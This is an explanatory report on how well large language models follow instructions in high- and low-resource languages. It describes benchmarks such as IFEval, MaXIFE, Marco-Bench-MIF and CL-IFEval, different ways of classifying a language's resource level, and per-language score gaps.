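# How well large language models follow instructions in high-resource and low-resource languages, and how the gap is measured

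## What do instruction-following tests measure, and what makes a language "low-resource"?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Instruction following is the ability to carry out a prompt, including any explicit conditions on the form or content of the answer, called constraints. For example, a user might ask for a summary in exactly three bullet points, or a letter without a certain word.

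Models meet constraints most reliably in English and a few other languages with abundant digital text, which researchers call high-resource. They do worse in low-resource languages, for which little digital text exists, such as Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria, and Quechua, spoken in the Andes. People who do not speak English mostly write to a model in their own language, as Liu, Ma and colleagues point out in *MAXIFE* (2025), so an English score is a poor guide to the answers they will get.

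To measure this gap, researchers must evaluate a model's answers and quantify a language's resources. They do both in different ways, which affects how large the gap appears.

### Constraints that a program can check

Human graders are slow and expensive, and they may disagree. Another language model can do the grading, but it makes mistakes. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, avoided both problems by using only constraints that a short program can verify, such as a length of 450 to 500 words. A request for a funny tone would not qualify, because readers have no common standard for what is funny.

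Their test, IFEval, has 541 English prompts that use 25 kinds of verifiable constraint. Some set the length of the reply in words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid particular words, or set how often a letter must appear. Many govern layout, such as bullet points, a title in double angle brackets or an answer in JSON format. The rest include rules about capital letters, commas, closing phrases and the language of the reply.

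To build the prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple task such as writing an essay. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, before editing every prompt by hand. Without the rephrasing, a high score might mean only that a model handles one particular wording well.

One of the prompts asks for a haiku about a yacht. The reply must be entirely in Italian, contain the letter n at least four times, and have no commas. Suppose a model opens with "Ecco, il tuo haiku:" ("Here is your haiku") and continues "Vele nel vento / lo yacht scivola piano / notte sul mare" (sails in the wind, the yacht glides slowly, night on the sea). The reply is in Italian and has exactly four n's, but the comma after "Ecco" breaks the rule against commas.

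Strict scoring checks the reply without changing it, and this reply meets two of its three constraints. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints in the test that the model meets, so the reply gets credit for two. (Zhou and colleagues call each constraint an "instruction".) Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reply meets every constraint, so this reply gets no credit.

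Loose scoring is more forgiving because it also checks altered copies of the reply. The program removes the first line, the last line, formatting marks such as asterisks, or any combination of these, which makes eight versions including the original. A constraint counts as met if any version meets it. Removing the first line of the yacht reply also removes the comma, so the reply passes all three checks.

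Suppose a second model gives the same reply but ends the poem with "sera sul mare" (evening on the sea), which leaves three n's. The reply meets one constraint under strict scoring and two under loose scoring, and it fails the prompt either way.

| Score | First reply | Second reply | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Instruction-level, strict | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 50% |
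| Prompt-level, loose | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 50% |
| Instruction-level, loose | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 83% |

The same two replies can score anywhere from 0% to 83%, depending on which score is used. The spread is smaller over 541 prompts. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in November 2023, it scored 76.9% at prompt level and 83.6% at instruction level under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. Google's PaLM 2 Small, a weaker model, ranged from 43.1% to 59.1% across the same four scores. The choice of score made about twice as much difference for the weaker model, so it may also matter more in languages where models are weak.

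Loose scoring allows harmless habits such as a friendly opening line, but it also passes some answers that break the rules. If a prompt allows at most 300 words, deleting the first line can bring an overlong answer under the limit. And because the program checks each constraint separately, an answer can pass if one version satisfies the first constraint and another satisfies the second, even when no single version satisfies both. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose scores as a complement to the strict ones.

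### What a program cannot check, and how checklists help

The scoring of the yacht prompt doesn't require the response to be a haiku or mention a yacht, so a shopping list in Italian with four n's and no commas would get full marks.

IFEval also doesn't test helpfulness, truth or tone. In one prompt, the model must explain to teenagers how to get a satellite timestamp on an Android phone, using at least four sentences and the letter n at least three times. The scoring program counts the sentences and the n's but doesn't check whether the steps work or whether a teenager could follow them, so a confident and entirely wrong answer can score 100%. A high score is evidence of little beyond the model's ability to follow explicit, mostly formal conditions.

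Much of the multilingual work is modeled on IFEval because a program can check some instructions, such as how many bullet points to use, the same way in Yoruba as in English. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) translates IFEval's prompts into French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba. *IndicIFEval* (2026) applies the same idea to 14 Indic languages, and *EUROALPACA* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) gathers IFEval-style prompts for 50 European languages and regional varieties.

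A second family of tests covers more of what users want by turning each prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 558 instructions written in English and translated into Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Two of its five categories of constraint, format and number, resemble IFEval's. The other three are content (what the answer must include or leave out), style (tone and manner) and situation (an assumed role or setting). Each instruction has its own questions, such as whether every section keeps to two sentences. The language model GPT-4o acts as judge, reading the answer and replying yes or no to each question. The questions stay in English whatever the language of the answer, so that the judge applies the same standard to every language.

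A checklist can catch a shopping list presented as a haiku, but it covers only what the prompt demands. If a checklist item is whether the answer discusses scientific research, the judge can mark it as met even when the discussion is full of errors. The method also loses IFEval's main advantage, since the score now depends on how well the judge understands Swahili.

Liu and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their test, MaXIFE, pairs 795 everyday questions with 47 kinds of constraint in 23 languages. Programs check 32 of the kinds, and an AI judge checks those that require understanding meaning, such as constraints on tone. For many constraints, a response can earn partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1.

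Similar terms can mean different things in different tests, which matters when comparing their tables. Li and colleagues report an "instruction following rate", the share of prompts in which the answer satisfies every question. This corresponds to IFEval's prompt-level accuracy. IFEval's instruction-level accuracy corresponds to their "requirement following rate". MaXIFE also uses "strict" and "loose" differently from IFEval. Its loose score averages the partial credits and doesn't involve deleting opening lines, as IFEval's does, while its strict score counts anything short of full compliance as zero. Four constraints with marks of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 therefore give a loose score of 50% and a strict score of 25%.

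### Why speaker numbers are a poor guide

A language can have many speakers but little text on the web. The usual way to measure how much text a language has is to find its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers draw on for training text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compares these shares with speaker numbers for 30 languages. The rows below come from its table, which uses a 2026 crawl and counts both native and second-language speakers.

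| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | more than 1,500 | 41.06% |
| German | 135 | 5.98% |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% |
| Thai | 70 | 0.37% |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37% |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% |

A language's share of Common Crawl pages can differ widely from its share of speakers. Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers as Basque but the same share of pages, and Finnish has the same share as Thai with less than a tenth of the speakers. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Chinese accounts for 14.3% of the world's speakers and 5.6% of pages, while German accounts for 1.6% of speakers and 5.7% of pages.

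The table by Burkert and colleagues does not include Hindi, Swahili or Yoruba, and the evidence for these three is coarser. *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026) reports that Hindi has more than 600 million speakers, over 340 million of them native. Yet W3Techs, which surveys websites rather than individual pages, puts Hindi at 0.1% of websites or less in every month of a year-long series. For August 2026, W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* lists English at 49.5% and German at 5.9%.

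Yoruba has over 35 million native speakers, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), nearly as many as Polish. But *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) reports that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of a large multilingual web corpus and less than 5% of Wikipedia's 65 million articles. Swahili ranks third among African languages by Wikipedia articles and fourth by web documents. Swahili and Yoruba each account for only a fraction of the African share of the web corpus.

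A widely spoken language can have little online text, partly because people do not always write online in the language they speak at home. Burkert and colleagues give the example of Tagalog, which has about 80 million speakers, although the Philippine web is mostly in English.

Speaker counts also depend on definitions. The count for Swahili depends heavily on who qualifies as a speaker. One widely used table from 2020 lists 18 million, but *Natural language processing for African languages* ranks Swahili ahead of Hausa, which has over 40 million native speakers. For Quechua, the count depends on what qualifies as one language. The whole group has about 7 million speakers, but the Cusco-Collao variety that Burkert and colleagues tested has fewer than a million.

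Some direct evidence suggests that the amount of text available in a language matters more than its social standing. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the grammar of 2,660 languages. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text collections predicted accuracy better than geography, language family or sociolinguistic factors did. Knowing facts about grammar is a different skill from following instructions, so the finding only indirectly supports using available text to measure how well-resourced a language is.

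### Four yardsticks for resource level

The most cited scheme is that of Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted languages into six groups by how much labelled and unlabelled data each one has. Labelled data is text to which people have added the answers that a program should learn, such as the topic of each article. Joshi and colleagues measured it by counting the datasets in two large catalogues. Unlabelled data is plain text, which they measured by counting Wikipedia pages.

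| Class | Joshi and colleagues' name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Fijian |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Swahili |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Afrikaans |
| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Hindi |
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, German |

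The scheme covers almost 2,500 languages with one rule, but it is a snapshot from 2020 and counts every dataset as one unit regardless of size. Some placements look odd. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which restates the classes, lists Slovene, the national language of an EU member state, as an example of class 0.

Common Crawl shares are closer to what a model learns from, and new crawls keep them current. But they depend on a program that identifies each page's language and recognises only 160 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The program can name up to three languages for a page, and the published share counts only the first. Burkert and colleagues warn that the counts are probably too low for languages in non-Latin scripts, among them Khmer, Tigrinya and Assamese. The shares also don't reflect how long the pages are or how much of their text is usable. A language's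 share falls when English grows faster, even if the language has lost no pages.

Token counts avoid some of these problems. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models process text. Sant and colleagues counted tokens in the cleaned part of MADLAD-400, a multilingual collection of web text. They call a language high-resource if it has at least 5 billion clean tokens, medium from 100 million up to 5 billion, and low below 100 million or where the collection has no separate clean section for it. This measures the absolute amount of text, which is arguably what one wants to know. The cut-offs are still a matter of choice, since languages with 90 million and 110 million tokens land in different groups though nothing suggests that a model would perform differently on them.

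Liu and colleagues instead built a composite of speaker numbers, presence on the web, the maturity of language tools, and how much a language can draw on resources for related languages. Portuguese rates as high-resource because it has 4.2% of web content and over a million Wikipedia entries, despite a modest number of native speakers. Romanian benefits from data and tools made for other Romance languages, while Georgian has no such well-resourced relatives, which lowers its rating. These shared resources may well affect a model's performance, and a plain count of text misses them. One drawback is that feedback from linguists and native speakers also shapes the final grouping, so an outsider cannot recompute it as they could a token count. Another is that the composite includes speaker numbers, the weakest of the indicators.

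### One language, four ratings

Hindi's resource level depends heavily on the classification used. Joshi and colleagues put it in class 4, one below the top, while Li and colleagues call it low-resource. Liu and colleagues rate it as medium, as do Ojewale and colleagues, who chose their languages by Common Crawl coverage. *IndicIFEval* treats it as high-resource, which is reasonable relative to the thirteen other Indic languages but much less so relative to German.

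The rating by Li and colleagues is the hardest to defend. They cite Joshi and colleagues as the basis for their three levels, but they put Russian in the middle level and Hindi in the lowest. Joshi and colleagues put Russian and Hindi in the same class, and put Swahili, the other language in Li and colleagues' lowest level, two classes further down. Averaging the results for Hindi and Swahili as "low-resource languages" would hide a large difference between them. Qwen-2.5-72B, one of the models Li and colleagues tested, met every requirement in 51.3% of the Hindi prompts and 10.4% of the Swahili ones.

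Arabic's classification also varies. Li and colleagues rate it as medium, while Burkert and colleagues put it in their top tier, above Czech and Indonesian, which both have larger shares of Common Crawl. Burkert and colleagues rank it this high because the leading AI companies put dedicated work into Arabic after the initial training. This is sensible to consider, but it changes the label's meaning from how much text exists in a language to how much attention developers give it.

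Two studies can therefore report different gaps for "low-resource languages" just because they define the term differently, even if their results for each model and language agree. *RAN: Resource Abundance Notation*, which Common Crawl lists among the papers at AmericasNLP, a workshop on the indigenous languages of the Americas, proposes a standard way to state how much data a language has. For now, a score for a named language, reported with its token count or Common Crawl share, is much easier to interpret than a score for a resource tier.

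## How far do scores fall from high-resource to low-resource languages?

The strongest models of 2024 scored moderately lower in most languages than in English, and much lower in the lowest-resource ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost roughly 6 to 17 percentage points between English and low-resource languages such as Zulu, Nepali and Telugu, and between 17 and 47 points in Yoruba and Quechua. Smaller and older models lost far more, some of them even in high-resource languages such as German.

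These figures come from tests that publish a separate score for each language. Liu and colleagues tested five commercial models on MaXIFE's 795 prompts in 23 languages. Four of the models date from 2024, and the fifth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, first appeared in 2023. The prompts began as everyday requests that people submitted through a questionnaire. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote similar requests and translated the full set, and native speakers corrected the translations. Professional translators translated the constraints.

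*Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extended IFEval's 541 prompts to 30 languages and tested 25 models, nearly all from 2024. It also replaced references that would seem foreign, so a story about Thanksgiving might become one about Diwali. A Nepali prompt therefore doesn't always match the English one exactly.

CL-IFEval is Ojewale and colleagues' translation of IFEval. They used Google Translate and had at least two native speakers check each language. They dropped the prompts about capital letters, which the Arabic and Hindi scripts lack, leaving 371 prompts in each of six languages. All six models they tested are open-weight, meaning that the developers publish the trained model for others to download and run.

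The three sets of scores can't be compared directly. MaXIFE's loose score allows partial credit, while the main CL-IFEval table reports strict prompt-level accuracy, a much harder standard to meet. Zeng and colleagues don't name the score in their table of languages, but it is presumably the mean of IFEval's four scores, because each model's average in the table is within about a point of that mean.

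### Most low-resource languages

The first three rows below show Liu and colleagues' averages for their resource groups, and the other rows show single languages. All are loose scores in percent.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 high-resource languages | 84.5 | 84.9 | 79.1 | 76.9 | 68.2 |
| 8 medium-resource languages | 82.5 | 82.5 | 76.6 | 72.3 | 58.7 |
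| 8 low-resource languages | 73.8 | 71.2 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 31.5 |
| English | 84.9 | 86.2 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 69.6 |
| Indonesian | 87.8 | 84.3 | 78.3 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Hindi | 74.1 | 78.2 | 69.4 | 67.9 | 51.4 |
| Zulu | 76.3 | 75.1 | 65.0 | 60.3 | 30.1 |
| Telugu | 71.3 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Quechua | 68.2 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 48.4 | 29.5 |

The four models from 2024 score only 2 to 5 points lower in medium-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but 11 to 14 points lower in low-resource ones. Quechua accounts for much of GPT-4o's loss. Without it, GPT-4o's low-resource average would be 75.8% instead of 71.2%, and its loss would shrink from about 14 points to 9. Its scores in the other seven low-resource languages range from 69.0% in Telugu to 80.1% in Kyrgyz, and the Kyrgyz score is higher than its score in Korean, which Liu and colleagues rate as medium-resource.

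Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern with different prompts and mostly different languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in their study, scored 90.3% in English and 62.3% in Yoruba. It scored between 74.5% and 87.3% in the other 28 languages, which include French and German as well as Swahili, Nepali, Urdu and Kazakh. The table shows some of their models.

| Model | English | German | Nepali | Swahili | Kazakh | Yoruba |
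|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.3 | 84.4 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 75.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 84.2 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 74.8 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 82.3 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 64.2 | 37.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 89.5 | 87.3 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 63.9 | 24.8 |
| Mistral Large | 81.9 | 83.4 | 63.6 | 54.6 | 49.2 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4 | 51.0 | 22.1 | 32.0 | 26.1 | 16.3 |
| Average of all 25 models | 76.2 | 70.7 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 44.8 | 29.2 |

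Claude 3.5 Sonnet met constraints only slightly less often in Swahili than in German, while most other models of the time showed a larger drop. Llama 3.3 70B slightly outscored Claude in English but trailed it by 8 points in Swahili and 25 in Yoruba, a difference that an English leaderboard would not have shown.

### Yoruba and Quechua

Four of the 25 models scored above 40% in Yoruba, all commercial: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Mistral Large scored higher in German than in English but only 17.8% in Yoruba, about the same as much smaller models.

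The strangest result in MaXIFE is in Quechua, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 29 points, although the two are within about a point of each other in English and in Zulu. Claude scores 68.2% in Quechua, almost the same as in Tamil. Liu and colleagues attribute low Quechua scores to fundamental gaps in training data, which may be right for GPT-4o but doesn't explain Claude's result. Anthropic may have trained Claude on more Quechua text, or Claude may make better use of a small amount, but the published scores are not enough to tell which.

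Two features of the test could distort the comparison. First, Liu and colleagues warn that the Quechua prompts may still contain subtle shifts in meaning. But poor translation would probably lower every model's score, so it is a weak explanation for a difference between two models given the same prompts. Second, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the AI judge, so it graded some of its own answers. Favouritism could account for a few points of the 29-point difference, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because the judge graded only 15 of the 47 kinds of constraint and Claude has no comparable lead in any other language.

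How far scores fall from English depends on whether one looks at the best model or at the average. Zeng and colleagues summarise their results as a gap of 25 to 35 points between high-resource and low-resource languages. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that range fits Yoruba, which is 28 points below English, but not Kazakh (15 points), Nepali (10) or Swahili (9). When scores are averaged over all 25 models, Nepali, Swahili and Kazakh fall within the range, at 26 to 31 points below English, while Yoruba is 47 points below.

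The text of *Marco-Bench-MIF* is also unreliable on individual languages. Zeng and colleagues write that even Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores only 50–60% in Yoruba, Nepali and Kazakh, but their own table has 62.3%, 80.2% and 75.6%. They give Llama 3.3 70B's Urdu score as 54.7%, but in the table that is its Ukrainian score, and its Urdu score is 73.7%. They also quote a score for Hindi, which is not one of the 30 languages. This section uses the figures from the table.

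### Weaker models lose more, and lose it sooner

An average over many models depends partly on which models the researchers chose. The Swahili average of 49.7% combines five models that scored above 70% with ten that scored below 40%, so hardly any model scored near the average. The low scorers include most of the small models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, already scored 20 points lower in German than in English.

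GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 29% and 34% in all eight of MaXIFE's low-resource languages, including Kyrgyz, Tamil and Quechua. Scores this similar are probably near the test's floor, the score that unusable answers still get by accidentally meeting some constraints. Its 29.5% in Quechua is therefore weak evidence of how much worse it followed instructions in Quechua than in Zulu.

Ojewale and colleagues give the most detailed results for models that an organisation can run on its own machines. The figures are for strict prompt-level accuracy.

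| Model and year of release | English | French | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 87.6 | 61.5 | 56.6 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 17.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 75.2 | 53.4 | 50.4 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 22.9 |
| Aya Expanse 32B (2024) | 74.9 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 46.9 | 49.9 | 18.1 |
| Aya 23 35B (2024) | 67.1 | 48.8 | 40.4 | 43.9 | 40.7 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (2024) | 59.6 | 41.8 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 21.8 | 18.6 |
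| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 56.1 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 12.4 |

English scores range from 56% to 88%, and Yoruba scores from 12% to 23%. Skill in English hardly carries over to Yoruba here. Qwen3-8B has the highest English score by 12 points but ranks fourth in Yoruba, behind Mistral 7B, which it beats by 28 points in English. Only about three prompts separate second place from fourth in Yoruba, so the order of those models means little. The two Aya models do no better in Yoruba than the rest, although Cohere built them for multilingual use.

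The drop from English to French and Spanish is surprisingly large for languages with so much text. Qwen3-8B loses 26 points in French and 31 in Spanish. If the models were really that much worse in French, their scores should drop on other tests too. Three of the models also appear in Zeng and colleagues' table. The comparison below uses the mean of IFEval's four scores for both tests.

| Model | Test | English | French | Spanish | Arabic | Yoruba |
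|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | CL-IFEval | 79.9 | 58.7 | 55.6 | 53.0 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Marco-Bench-MIF | 74.4 | 72.5 | 72.6 | 67.6 | 30.1 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | CL-IFEval | 79.3 | 60.7 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 26.5 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | Marco-Bench-MIF | 74.3 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 19.1 |
| Aya 23 35B | CL-IFEval | 72.3 | 56.0 | 47.4 | 50.2 | 19.6 |
| Aya 23 35B | Marco-Bench-MIF | 60.0 | 59.3 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 16.1 |

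For the same models, the gap between English and French is 16 to 21 points on CL-IFEval but less than 2 on Marco-Bench-MIF. Most of the French and Spanish gap on CL-IFEval therefore seems to come from the test rather than the models. The checking programs may be one cause. Zeng and colleagues adapted them to each language for Marco-Bench-MIF, while Ojewale and colleagues describe no such step for CL-IFEval. Scores fall by 44 points or more from English to Yoruba on both tests for all three models, so that gap is much less likely to be an accident of translation or scoring in one study.

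### Which constraints suffer

How far scores fall depends on the kind of constraint. In English, GPT-4o scored above 95% on MaXIFE's constraints of style, tone and content. In Indonesian, its scores stayed high overall but fell on constraints that require particular keywords or exact repetition, such as making the first sentence identical to the last. Liu and colleagues report larger drops on the same kinds of constraint in Telugu. Rules about punctuation and other marks were especially hard in Telugu, which they link to its non-Latin script. Scores on style and tone stayed high across languages.

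A user in a lower-resource language may therefore get an answer that has the right style and tone but breaks a precise rule. This matters little in a message to a friend, but more when a program needs a fixed format or a form requires certain wording. Part of the contrast could come from the scoring, however, because an AI judge assesses style and tone while programs check most of the precise constraints.

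On CL-IFEval, Yoruba was the weakest language in most groups of constraints. Every model failed every Yoruba prompt in the group that covers how an answer starts and ends, such as closing with a given phrase. Ojewale and colleagues treat this as a failure of the models, but a faulty translation or check could produce the same result. A score of zero for every model is suspicious because the same models meet some constraints in most other groups.

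### Comparison with fixed-answer tests

Developers more often report multilingual ability using tests where each question has one correct answer. Belebele, for example, has 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages and covers 122 languages. If such tests showed the same gaps as instruction-following tests, it would be hard to justify the extra work of writing constraints and checkers in every language.

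Ojewale and colleagues ran their six models on Belebele as well as CL-IFEval. They define the gap as the difference, in percentage points, between a model's scores in its best and worst languages.

| Model | CL-IFEval: English, French, Spanish | Belebele: English, French, Spanish | CL-IFEval: all six languages | Belebele: all six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0 | 3.0 | 69.8 | 62.9 |
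| Aya 23 35B | 26.7 | 5.0 | 51.2 | 54.1 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 25.9 | 4.2 | 56.9 | 60.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.8 | 3.7 | 52.3 | 52.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22.4 | 6.9 | 43.7 | 57.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6 | 15.9 | 41.0 | 50.1 |

Among the three high-resource languages, every model has a larger gap on instructions than on Belebele, usually by about 20 points or more. When Arabic and Hindi are added, the instruction gap is larger for four of the six models. When Yoruba is also added, it is larger only for Qwen3-8B, and Gemma's two gaps are nearly equal.

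The size of a drop in points depends on the starting score, and the models start lower on CL-IFEval. Mixtral scores 56% in English on CL-IFEval and 85% on Belebele, so its CL-IFEval score has less room to fall. The reversal therefore does not mean that instruction following holds up better in Yoruba. The models score near the bottom on both tests in that language. Their Belebele scores range from 28% to 41%, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options.

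Ojewale and colleagues conclude that fixed-answer tests hide large differences among high-resource languages. This conclusion rests on CL-IFEval's large French and Spanish gaps, which Marco-Bench-MIF does not reproduce. For the three models common to both studies, each model's Marco-Bench-MIF scores vary by only 1 to 3 points among English, French and Spanish, less than its Belebele scores do. The conclusion therefore looks doubtful for these three models, and nobody has yet checked it for the others with a second instruction test.

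Ojewale and colleagues have no Yoruba results for two other fixed-answer tests, so these add little about low-resource languages. M-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, gave gaps of 4 to 8 points among English, French and Spanish, similar to those on Belebele. M-GSM, a set of school mathematics problems, gave gaps of 8 to 29 points, and Gemma's gap was larger there than on instructions.

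They built their own Yoruba mathematics test by translating 100 problem templates and varying the names and numbers. Qwen3-8B solved 86.8% of the English problems and 13.8% of the Yoruba ones, and no model scored higher in Yoruba. All six models had a larger overall gap in mathematics than in following instructions. Their weakness in Yoruba is evidently general, so the way developers train models to obey constraints is probably not the only cause.

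### Results from 2026

All the instruction-following scores above are for models that their developers have since replaced, and newer scores for individual low-resource languages are scarce. Some developers now report MaXIFE results for new models but publish only an average. Alibaba Cloud, for example, gives a single accuracy over 23 language settings for Qwen3.5, which it released in February 2026. Such an average can hide a very low score in one language. GPT-4o averaged 79.6% over the 23 languages of MaXIFE despite scoring 39.5% in Quechua. If it had done as well in Quechua as in the other languages, the average would have risen by less than 2 points.

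*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) comes closest to a current test of very low-resource languages, though it tests only one constraint, answering in the language the user asks for. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The test covered short stories and tutoring conversations in 203 languages and longer texts in 141, and a language-identification program checked the replies.

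The models wrote most of the short texts in the requested language. For longer writing, Mukherjee and colleagues grouped the languages by Joshi and colleagues' six classes. All five models did almost perfectly in class 5, the best-resourced, and performed similarly to one another in classes 2 to 4. In classes 0 and 1, which contain the vast majority of the languages Joshi and colleagues classified, the models replied in the right language much less reliably and differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best in these two classes, although it did not lead in translation or programming.

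The models were allowed to decline, but they rarely did. In the shorter tasks they usually attempted an answer more than 94% of the time, even where the result was poor, so when a reply isn't in the requested language, the user generally gets no warning. Some of the failures in the bottom classes may come from the test rather than the models, because a translation model produced the prompts and language identification programs make more mistakes in languages with little text. The test also checks only the language of the reply, which is the easiest part of the task, so a reply in Wolof can pass even if it ignores every other condition in the prompt.

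*NaijaFacts* (2026) tests knowledge of facts about Nigeria and requires answers in the language of the question. Six frontier models, including Claude Opus 5, scored highest in English, followed by Nigerian Pidgin, then Hausa and Igbo at about the same level, then Yoruba. This order matches how much each language appears on the web. Two smaller models adapted to Nigerian languages scored far lower, and their scores fell in the same direction. Although the benchmark tests a different ability from following constraints, its results make it unlikely that Yoruba's low instruction-following scores were due only to the 2024 models or to IFEval's translated prompts.

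The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* shows that an easy task can hide the gap. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Machine translation, which requires the model to write as well as read, was harder. Translation scores were much higher for Swahili than for the other African languages, and Yoruba and Wolof were among the weakest. The translation results are probably the better guide to how well models follow constraints, because that also requires writing.

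No instruction-following scores from 2026 appear to exist for indigenous languages of the Americas or the Pacific. Burkert and colleagues test Quechua and Fijian, but on translation and grammar. The MaXIFE scores for Quechua, from models of 2024 and earlier, seem to be the most recent instruction-following scores for any indigenous language of the Americas.

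## How closely do scores follow the amount of text, and which languages break the pattern?

Models follow instructions worse in low-resource languages as a group, but that doesn't show that scores rise steadily with the amount of text. The two groups could differ on average even if extra text made no difference within either, for example if developers trained carefully for a fixed list of languages and neglected the rest. More Yoruba text should help if scores rise with the amount of text, but if they depend on the list, it might do little until a developer adds Yoruba.

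The instruction-following studies with the most languages mainly compare groups of languages. Liu and colleagues write that performance "strongly correlates" with resources but give no correlation coefficient. Within their high-resource group, scores don't seem to follow the amount of text. Swedish has the highest average (81.4%), while Chinese (77.0%) and Japanese (76.4%) have the lowest, although both have far more text online than Swedish.

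### Correlations for other abilities

Researchers have measured how closely scores follow the amount of text in translation, grammar and text matching, usually with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient, r, is 1 when scores rise in a straight line with the amount of text, while Spearman's is 1 whenever languages rank in the same order on both, regardless of the distances between them. Because English has hundreds of thousands of times as many web pages as Fijian, researchers often take the logarithm of the amount of text, so that each tenfold increase counts equally.

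Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back again, and three AI judges rated how much of the meaning survived. The average score correlates with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl at r = 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.94. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fijian scores 0.29 and German 0.88, which is a rise of about 0.12 for each tenfold increase in text. Related languages often have similar amounts of text, so the 29 languages are not fully independent evidence. But the correlation is nearly the same among the ten Indo-European languages (0.86) as among the other nineteen (0.84).

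*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tests embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare the meanings of texts. A model passes an item if it places a sentence closer to its correct English translation than to a near-copy with a changed meaning, such as an added "not". Average accuracy tends to be higher for languages with more text in CC-100, a collection of web text, with a Spearman correlation of 0.77 on one set of sentences and 0.73 on another. For one model, whose developers published how much text they used in each language, accuracy followed the amount used in later training for the task more closely than the amount used in general training. The same may be true of instruction following, because developers teach much of that skill after general training.

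Arčon and colleagues summarise a grammar test in 101 languages, in which scores also correlated strongly with how often a language occurs in Common Crawl.

*The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues, 2025) reports the main contrary result. It tested 14 small models on sorting sentences by topic and compared accuracy with each language's share of the model's training text. The correlation never exceeded 0.18 for the XGLM models. It was 0.41 to 0.68 for BLOOM and 0.20 to 0.40 for BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM with extra training on instructions. The six classes of Joshi and colleagues predicted accuracy better for BLOOM and BLOOMZ, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.80. If only text volume mattered, a language's share of the training text should predict accuracy better than these classes do, since a model learns only from the text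 in its own training set.

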